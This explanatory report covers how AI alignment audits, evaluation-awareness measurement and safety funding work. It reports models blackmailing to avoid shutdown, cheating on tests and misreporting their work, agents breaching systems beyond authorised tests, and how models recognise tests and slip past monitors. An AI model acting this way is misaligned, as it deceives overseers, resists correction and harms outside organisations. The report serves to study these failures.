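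### How an automated audit works

An audit begins with a scenario, a short description of a situation in which a model might misbehave. In one of Leike's examples, the model is a shopping assistant on the dark web. In another, it faces shutdown unless it harms people.

An auditor model then acts out the scenario with the target, the model under test. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If one approach is unproductive, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. It can also insert words as if the target had written them, to see whether the target will continue a misdeed it appears to have begun. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it out of 10 for several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deception, flattery and needless refusal. The audit score for each kind is the average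 over all the transcripts.

Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview used about 1,150 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Two auditors each worked through them, for a total of about 2,300 investigations, each with up to dozens of conversations. One auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with fewer safeguards. The other was Mythos Preview itself, which was much better at drawing out bad behaviour. Each auditor's model also served as the judge. A model that grades itself might be lenient, but the choice of auditor did not change the overall trends between models, and Anthropic found no sign of favouritism. The two models could still share a blind spot, since they come from the same family.

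Petri, a public version of the test, partly deals with this by averaging grades given by models from three companies. On Petri, an early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top among models from several developers.

An average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 1 is the lowest score. The average is 1.09 if 99 transcripts score 1 and one scores 10, but also if 91 score 1 and nine score 2. The first model did something terrible once, while the second was slightly off nine times. The average also depends on which scenarios the auditors chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It is most useful for comparing two models on the same scenarios.

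Even that comparison can slightly favor newer models, because some of Anthropic's scenarios continue real sessions in which earlier models behaved badly. A new model with equally serious faults in other situations would look better on these scenarios, although Anthropic doubts that this affected its results much.

### Falling scores in 2025

Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning to train models, and some of the first results were bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. In tests, most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

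The audit scores then fell, and lower scores are better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions also suggested that alignment had improved, and Leike admits that his memo "didn't age well".

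He thinks the most important lesson is how well simple remedies worked. To deal with blackmail and similar behaviour, his colleagues made some example responses, prompts for reward training and data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behaviour was close to zero.

This is real evidence against the fear that models would become steadily more deceptive as developers trained them harder with rewards. It also changed some people's minds. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on the theory of heavy-tailed reward errors, left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

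Leike does not go that far. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, improving an audit score would be like working towards a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. In Transformer's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. A score that improves severalfold in six months could still be very far from that.

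### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, by a wide margin, on essentially every measure. But it also says the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

Anthropic explains this by comparing models to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so the clients may be in more danger with the better guide.

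Suppose a laboratory gives an older model 1,000 consequential tasks and the model does something harmful in one of them. Its better-aligned successor does something harmful in only one task in 5,000, but people trust it with 20,000 tasks. The number of harmful actions then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 1/5{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 1/1{,}000} = \frac{20}{5} = 4.$$

The rate of harmful actions fell fivefold, but their number quadrupled. If each one also did twice as much damage, because the newer model is more capable and has access to more, the total harm would be eight times as great.

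These numbers are invented, but Anthropic observed the same pattern. Mythos Preview acted recklessly less often than earlier models, yet the company saw more incidents. It attributes the increase mainly to wider use, and partly to worse behaviour in early versions. The model's reckless actions also tended to have more dramatic consequences. In monitored use inside the company, the model tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its completions, which could still mean nearly a thousand attempts in ten million completions.

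Safeguards can bring the harm back down. Anthropic separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. If safeguards stopped three of every four harmful actions by the newer model in the example, and none by the older one, the totals would be equal again. Audit scores are evidence only about the attempts, so a company could become safer without its scores improving, or less safe while they improve.

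Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, says in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models across the field have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions. Drawing real ones would require measuring alignment and stakes in comparable units, which nobody has.

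### When a model recognises the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers weakened its ability to recognise tests. Part of the improvement in audit scores might therefore come from models getting better at spotting audits. To find out how much, researchers need to detect evaluation awareness and measure its effect on behaviour.

The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to read the model's output, which sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. By this measure, awareness was about 30% more common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks most of the increase came from Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

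A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic examined the tested model's activations with an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. The researchers applied it at the start of each reply, then had another model check the descriptions for signs that the tested model had recognised a test. In one scenario, a simulated bank customer hinted at suicidal thoughts. The tested model gently offered a crisis line, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person, but the verbaliser described the conversation as a safety test.

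For a second method, the researchers averaged the model's activations on prompts that present a situation as a test and subtracted the average for matching prompts that don't. This gave a direction associated with testing, and they measured how far the activations in each transcript pointed along it. The results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's, so at least one of the two methods must often misidentify which conversations the model takes for tests.

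Anthropic first removed the scenarios that openly mention testing. In the rest, the researchers found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 83.0% of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unwritten. The company's summary gives a much higher figure, about 29% of transcripts. It probably counts separate conversations instead of turns, because 71.3% of those conversations showed no unwritten awareness. Most full investigations contained some unwritten awareness, partly because auditors sometimes end with a conversation that discusses the test openly. A reader could therefore see 7.6%, 29% or "most" for the same audit.

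For comparison, the researchers checked 465 real coding sessions and found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%). So the model could partly distinguish tests from routine work. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because real high-stakes situations might also look like tests.

Awareness of being tested was most common in scenarios where the model faced shutdown, acted alone with a great deal at stake, or discovered something unethical during an ordinary task. People most want to know what a model would do in these situations. For this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many frameworks assume. Anthropic, however, saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in the others,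 so recognising a test may not change what a model does.

To measure the effect on behaviour, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from such awareness. If $h$ is the model's list of activations and $v$ is a direction associated with testing, scaled to the typical size of the activations, the researchers replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h - 0.1\,v$$

at every stage of processing, and ran the audit again. A much stronger push would have made the model's output degenerate. They tried three directions, for recognising a test, for noticing monitoring, and for behaving differently when observed. They also tried random directions, in case any disturbance made the model behave worse.

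Misbehaviour rose moderately. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

That last comparison supports Leike's view that evaluation awareness explains little of the progress. Awareness explains improvement only to the extent that its effect has grown from one model to the next. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios and a new one in 5%. If steering raised the new model's rate to 7% and left the old model's unchanged, awareness would account for 2 of the 15 points of improvement. If steering also raised the old model's rate to 22%, the difference would still be 15 points, and awareness would explain none of the improvement.

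Leike also cites the development of Opus 4.5, during which Anthropic found and removed training data that caused much of the model's evaluation awareness. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If better recognition of tests had produced the lower misalignment scores, those scores should have risen as awareness fell. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

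The steering result is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how much awareness remained after steering. If steering removed only half of that awareness, the true effect could be twice as large. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic also did not try steering in its most realistic scenarios, where the target model works with real tools on an isolated computer.

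These figures also can't be compared with those for earlier models, because Anthropic had not used its method for measuring unwritten awareness on them. After reading the documentation for Opus 4.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later models would recognise tests better and mention it less. The Mythos Preview figures only partly fit the second half of his prediction, because most awareness was unwritten but written remarks also became more common. Anthropic found "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in a later model, Opus 4.8.

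Anthropic relies most on records of real use inside the company, which evaluation awareness can't distort in the same way. But its employees rarely put a model in situations as extreme as those in the audit. Barak says developers can use models to monitor other models because developers have not seen much scheming, meaning deliberate deception in pursuit of a hidden aim. If that changed, he thinks even measuring alignment would be hard, because models already know so much about their situation.

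### Training away the faults that testers can see

Even if models could not recognise tests, developers could lower the scores by fixing only what the tests find. Suppose a model has ten equally serious faults and the audit can detect six. If developers fix only those six, the score falls to zero while four faults remain.

Anthropic replies that it does not train models on its audits or on its monitoring of real use. It compares its procedure to how machine-learning researchers split data into three parts. The audits and monitoring are the test set. When researchers find a fault this way, they build a simple, separate test that reproduces it and use that test to try out fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source. For blackmail, finding a fix took several months, and the training data looked very different from the test. Anthropic has left some faults alone, such as models'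 tendency to leak evidence of wrongdoing without being asked, because it does not yet understand their causes well enough.

This is a good answer to the charge that developers simply teach models the test. A remedy that removes the cause of a fault may also remove related faults that the audit can't detect. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' second training set, which used ethical advice, improved behaviour on a separate assessment. But the audit isn't completely separate from training. Developers still use its findings to decide what to work on, so over time the model gets better mainly at what the audit covers. Anthropic acknowledges that the results influence training indirectly.

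Anthropic has also made mistakes that weaken its reply. A technical error let the software that assigned rewards read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reward-training episodes. If training rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model might have learned to leave out suspicious thoughts. The company doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

Its monitoring of training has gaps too. In a trial with realistic examples of cheating, an important part of the monitoring system flagged about 90% of them as severe. It missed, for example, a model that did only the graded part of a task and another that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Cheating of this kind, which makes work look better than it is, could therefore survive training and affect users.

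### Conduct in everyday work

A few days after Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, described that kind of behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He had mostly been using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for long, difficult tasks, often without anyone watching. He found that the models exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear. He would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest for doing the same.

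He once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It described the old code as there for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

On another, Greenblatt asked a model to compare and combine several attempts at a task with a numerical score. One attempt had scored highly by blatantly cheating. The model combined it with the others without mentioning this, and Greenblatt wasted time improving the result. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

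Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" at its release. Greenblatt gives three possible reasons for the difference: his use was unusual, Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to its own metrics and its staff's experience, and commercial incentives or other biases may have influenced its account.

The two sides may also differ partly because they meant different things by honesty. One of Anthropic's tests, covering over 100 programming tasks, grades whether a model bases its claims on what its tools actually reported or makes up results. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview had nearly perfect scores. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with clear intent either, but he had seen them mislead through emphasis and omission, as in the description of the old code.

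He also doubts that a fixed set of tasks can show progress, because models tend to misbehave most on tasks near the limit of what they can do, and that limit rises as they improve. A new model may cheat less on last year's tasks because it can now solve them honestly, but cheat just as much on the harder tasks people give it this year. Programming problems with no honest solution avoid this difficulty, because no model can become skilled enough to solve them. On such problems, even with clear instructions not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated about 20% of the time by Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic's results. He found this slight improvement over earlier models somewhat alarming because he assumed Anthropic had been trying to reduce the cheating.

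Greenblatt's evidence also has problems. It comes mainly from one person's experience, without a count of how many sessions went well, and he often couldn't tell whether a model was misaligned or just not capable enough. For tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used, he puts the chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it will be almost gone at about 45%. He thinks it is much more likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

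Later models fit the hopeful part of this forecast. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to keep quiet about flawed code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, the model more often did so if it judged the harm to be small.

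### Unauthorised actions during security tests

In the summer of 2026, misbehaviour by AI agents affected real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

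In a larger incident in July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

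These incidents don't give a rate of misbehaviour. The models had been asked to break into computers as part of tests, and Anthropic's models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company adds to its released products. Calculating a rate would also require the number of similar tests that went well. The incidents do show that failures of this kind can reach people outside the laboratory, which an audit in a simulated world can't show.

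Researchers usually worry that recognising tests makes models look too good, but mistaking a real situation for a test may also have contributed to real harm in Anthropic's incidents. According to Anthropic, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected it to the open internet. A model that takes a real situation for a test might do things it would avoid if it knew that real people were affected. This mistake can't be the whole explanation for the incident at the UK institute, whose testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

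Anthropic had anticipated some of this. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, it warned that the model sometimes took excessive measures to get around obstacles. During training, the model had tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, always to complete its task. Anthropic also listed errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security, and said that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. That same month, Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview would exaggerate its work less than earlier models, but that its most extreme actions would be worse.

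Anthropic apparently failed to foresee where this tendency would first cause trouble. Its assessment concentrated on models working inside the company, which might, for instance, tamper with safety research or copy themselves elsewhere. In the three July incidents, the weak point was a test environment that another organisation had set up. The April audit measured whether a model would help someone else with a cyberattack and whether it used tools recklessly. It had no separate measure for attacks on systems outside an authorised test, but the September audit of Mythos 5.1 has one.

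### Risk ratings and audit scores

During 2026, Anthropic also published overall ratings of the risk that misalignment in its models would contribute to a catastrophe. Changes in these ratings often didn't match changes in the alignment findings.

| Model | Anthropic's findings on alignment | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 | Very low but not negligible |
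| Mythos Preview | Best on essentially every measure | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Opus 4.8 | Similar to Mythos Preview on most measures | Same as for Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | No new worrying properties | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |

The series starts with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the ratings for the two later Opus models in *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 5*. Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June, fits the pattern because Anthropic rated its risk very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

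Anthropic's wording expressed more concern in April and again in August, but neither change followed from a bad audit. In April, the audit scores were the best Anthropic had seen, and it was concerned about what the model could do and how freely people used it. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, it reported no new concerning alignment properties. The change from "very low" to "low" came in an August risk report, and Anthropic attributes it to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

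Anthropic raised the rating because it was less sure of its arguments for a lower one, which doesn't necessarily mean it thinks its models got worse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in the same report that those arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The ratings are words, not probabilities, so they don't show how much less sure it was. Mowshowitz expects the true risk to keep rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment methods, and thinks the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

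### Tests that decide whether to go ahead

A bad test result can change what a company does. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could decide against the release without knowing how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the tests had shown that it could happen.

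Good results are harder to act on. Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. During that time, a team ran about a dozen quick checks, including an enlarged version of the audit and one with evaluation awareness suppressed. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when employees used the model for real work.

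Anthropic has since explained why the checks missed it. The worst behaviour tended to appear in very long working sessions, which the auditor model had trouble simulating. It was also so rare that the team would have needed many more transcripts to see it. Restricting the model to a few testers limited the variety of situations it was tested in, but letting more people use it would have defeated the purpose of holding it back. The team also had only a day, so it looked mainly for blatant failures. Anthropic plans to keep the 24-hour check for future models and to add a rehearsal on an earlier version and more tests in the software its employees use.

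## How do funders judge alignment research, and where do their measures mislead them?

Funders have to choose research before it has produced anything, and later decide whether to pay for more. Nobody can observe how much safer the research has made the world, so funders judge proposals and people at first, and afterwards count papers, researchers, money and jobs.

### How three funders choose

Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has run one of the largest open calls for technical safety work. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million over five months for research in 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. If the staff were interested, they asked for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would usually be enough.

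The funder admits that its list of topics is "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". This is sensible, because evaluators judge work better when they understand it, but it puts good ideas from unfamiliar areas at a disadvantage. The funder also set a high bar for conceptual work on future risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Results in both areas would be unusually hard to check, yet one of its two stated reasons for the call was to find techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems.

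The team also looks for neglected topics itself. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises placements with the grantmakers, mentions write-ups on a topic's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interviews with outside experts. (MATS is a training programme that matches junior safety researchers with mentors.)

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI and other long-term risks, makes much smaller grants, averaging about $38,000. In its early years, it chose them through a mixture of independent voting and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, while Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report a rate of 19.3% for the next eleven months. An application that succeeded in the first period might well have failed in the second, so winning a grant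 doesn't show that a project met a fixed standard.

The UK AI Security Institute has the most formal process. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists its five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and 200 for the budget, and they listed up to five earlier outputs. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applied, 101 reached the second stage and 60 won funding. The institute therefore did most of its selection using those short statements, and its published timetable allowed a week for that step.

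Of the three, the institute also gives the clearest account of how it checks results. It pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and its staff review a final report to check whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes. This protects public money, but it only measures whether researchers did what they promised. A team that discovers partway through that it is asking the wrong question therefore has a reason to continue.

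### Counting papers, people and money

Papers are the easiest output to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used an automated classifier to find about 30,000 AI safety papers published between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI papers. The count is a reasonable guide to how much academic attention the subject gets, but it leaves out much of the work that laboratories keep internal or publish only on blogs, and it depends on what the classifier counts as "safety". Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful, but not for what purpose. A funder would not have learned about the problems with sparse autoencoders from either number, because researchers went on writing and citing papers about them for years.

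A funder that rewards publication also encourages researchers to split results into several papers, choose projects they can finish by the next conference deadline, and describe ordinary machine-learning work as safety research.

Publication rates can also mislead because of timing. In an analysis of its 2025 alumni survey, MATS (2026) reports that 83% of respondents from one earlier cohort had published something since the programme, but only 33% from the most recent one. Recent alumni have had less time to publish, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the programme has got worse.

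Some funders count researchers instead. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks, commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb reasoned that such a short programme could contribute most by bringing in people who would not otherwise have become researchers in the field. It surveyed participants, tracked what they did afterwards, and estimated that 5–10% plausibly became safety researchers. The camp's preliminary cost estimate was $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp.

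A headcount gives equal weight to every new researcher. If a few people produce most of the valuable work, a programme that finds one of them may be worth more than another that trains fifty. Counting heads also rewards programmes for producing the researchers who are cheapest to train. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Another hundred junior researchers would raise the headcount even if nobody had time to supervise them.

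Money is even easier to add up. The Alignment Project's funding grew from £15 million to £27 million in its first round, which shows that governments, companies and charities care more than they did. But funding measures what the field consumes. If salaries and computing costs double, spending doubles without any more research being done. Organisations judged by their budgets also learn to raise money well. Thomas-Walters found that the best-funded training programmes tended to publish the least detail about their results, whereas AI Safety Camp, which had never received a grant from a major funder, published its outside assessment in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded organisations had less reason to do so.

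### What alumni careers show

Training programmes usually report how many of their alumni now work in AI safety. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field, checked how 17 programmes arrived at their figures. None had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had decided in advance which outcomes to measure.

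A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in safety, but 60 would have done so anyway. The programme has changed 20 careers. If employers could have filled 15 of those 20 jobs with equally good people, the field has gained five researchers, although the programme can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80%.

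MATS publishes more about its outcomes than most programmes. In its 2024 study, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 10% thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months. But only 46% of alumni answered, "possibly" and "probably" express very different degrees of confidence, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might have entered alignment research anyway.

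MATS warns that the 2025 survey, which has 123 respondents, overrepresents successful and engaged alumni and should count as an upper limit on the programme's effect. In the most recent cohort, 94% were classed as working for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a frontier laboratory, so the two categories must overlap almost completely. This overlap makes the figures hard to use, because a job at a frontier laboratory can involve making models safer, more capable, or both. According to the written summary, alumni credited the programme with new skills less often than with connections or a stronger CV, but in the table skills come first, with 32 mentions against 30 for the CV and 24 for connections.

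Programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so a better comparison is between those just above the cut-off and those just below it, since the two groups are probably much alike. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing how many people in each group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, which researchers could mostly establish from public profiles. Single cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

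For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a numerical score to cut about 2,200 applicants to roughly 600. Mentors then ranked the applicants to their own projects, and about 120 people received offers. The applicants who only just missed a place would therefore be hard to identify, because they are spread over dozens of separate lists.

Kidd raises a different objection. MATS exists mainly to get strong people into safety work sooner, and he thinks it isn't worth giving places to slightly weaker applicants for an experiment if only a few years remain before human-level AI. This is a serious argument against assigning places at random, but it doesn't apply to the near-miss comparison, which uses decisions the programme has already made.

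### A year of research as a unit of value

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to put different programmes on one scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures them in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant,

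$$\text{QARYs} = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt,$$

where $s$ is the weight for the person's role and $a$ their ability. Inside the integral, $h$ is the share of a full working year spent on research, $r$ the relevance of the topic, $p$ productivity, $d$ a discount for later work and $k$ the chance of still being in AI. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

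The Center's introductory example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work from year 2 to year 60. The programme changes the relevance of the topic they choose from 0 to 1. Leaving out discounts and the other adjustments, each student adds $0.02 \times 58 = 1.16$ QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

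Changing one assumption at a time has a large effect:

| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| As above | 58 |
| The topic is ten times as relevant | 580 |
| Half the students would have done the same research anyway | 29 |
| Research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay | 2.9 |
| Half would have done it anyway, and research loses 20% a year | 1.4 |

All of these assumptions are defensible. The Center chose the 20% discount on the grounds that early work in a young field shapes what follows. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would give up a research year today for less than a quarter of one then.

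With all adjustments included, the Center's estimates range from 4.7 QARYs per million dollars for the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive programme for high-school students, to 340 for small undergraduate stipends. Paying a talented scientist for a year scores 170, assuming the scientist is ten times as able as average. One reader checked the published code for this weight and found every ability setting equal to one, although the 170 can't be reached without the tenfold weight. A scientist of average ability would score 17, and the stipends would then look twenty times as good instead of twice as good.

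The Center used the same method for events aimed at professionals, and a $5,200 social at a large machine-learning conference scored 29,000. The social cost about $15 a head, and the model assumed that each guest's later research would become very slightly more relevant to safety. Many of the guests were professors, whom the model weighted tenfold. Nobody could detect such a small shift in a person's work, yet it made the social look about 170 times as good as hiring a scientist, so a funder that strictly followed the scores would pay for many such events.

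The Center did not recommend this. It described its inputs as first-pass guesses, mostly made after a moment's thought, and meant the models only to support decisions. The models do help show where people disagree. According to the Center, two plausible views about the relevance of research topics could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold, so a funder would learn more from arguing about relevance than from counting participants more precisely. The unit also leaves out anyone who doesn't do research, including politicians and lobbyists.

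### When safety research makes AI more capable

QARYs also can't represent harm from research, because the Center's lowest weight for relevance is zero. The UK institute's five criteria don't directly cover harm either. Yet alignment researchers have argued for years over whether one of their field's most successful inventions made the world safer or more dangerous.

That invention is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's preferences. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work because they wanted a way to give models goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year the company used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success brought a rush of money into AI.

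Critics conclude that RLHF sped up the race to build powerful systems and left less time to make them safe. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to get the simplest plausible method working before they could study its failures and build anything better. He also thought companies would have found RLHF or a substitute before long, since simpler methods such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, holding it back would have hidden what models could do, and progress might then have come more suddenly. But he did not think progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment.

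The disagreement is mostly about how much RLHF shortened the time left to solve alignment. Suppose the world had 60 months left, and RLHF made safety research 3% more productive. The total amount of safety research would rise by about 1% if RLHF also brought the deadline forward by one month, but fall by about 2% if it brought the deadline forward by three months. Nobody can estimate that change to within two months, so nobody can say even whether RLHF should get positive or negative credit. Kidd cites the RLHF dispute as a reason evaluating safety programmes takes specialist knowledge.

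This makes other measures less reliable too. People who only want a better product cite influential RLHF papers. In the 2024 MATS study, 49% of alumni said they had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and only 1.4% said capabilities. But someone who works on RLHF at a large company could reasonably give either answer.

### Asking experts

If counting fails, a funder can ask experts in the field. The best-known test of expert review comes from medicine. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

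All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good projects with each other. They would surely have agreed more if the set had included some hopeless proposals. Still, funders have to choose among good projects whenever they can't afford them all, and the experiment suggests that those choices are close to arbitrary.

More reviewers would help if they agree at least a little. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the reliability of an average over $k$ reviewers is

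$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43 and twelve give 0.75. But a small field doesn't have twelve spare experts for each proposal, and adding reviewers doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

Experts also change their minds about researchers. Thomas-Walters reports a case in which a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers on a ten-point scale of promise. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If the changes were independent and followed a bell curve, two people who started one point apart would have had about a 30% chance of switching order. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

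Reception on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum is a faster and rougher form of expert opinion. Votes show what interested readers noticed and liked, and established users' votes count for more. Voting favours clear writing on topics already under discussion, and it adds to the influence of the few senior people whose views steer the field. The comments are often more useful than the votes. For example, a commenter noticed that the Center's ability weight was missing from its code.

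### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of independent experts grade whole companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel uses evidence collected by the institute's staff and grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people.

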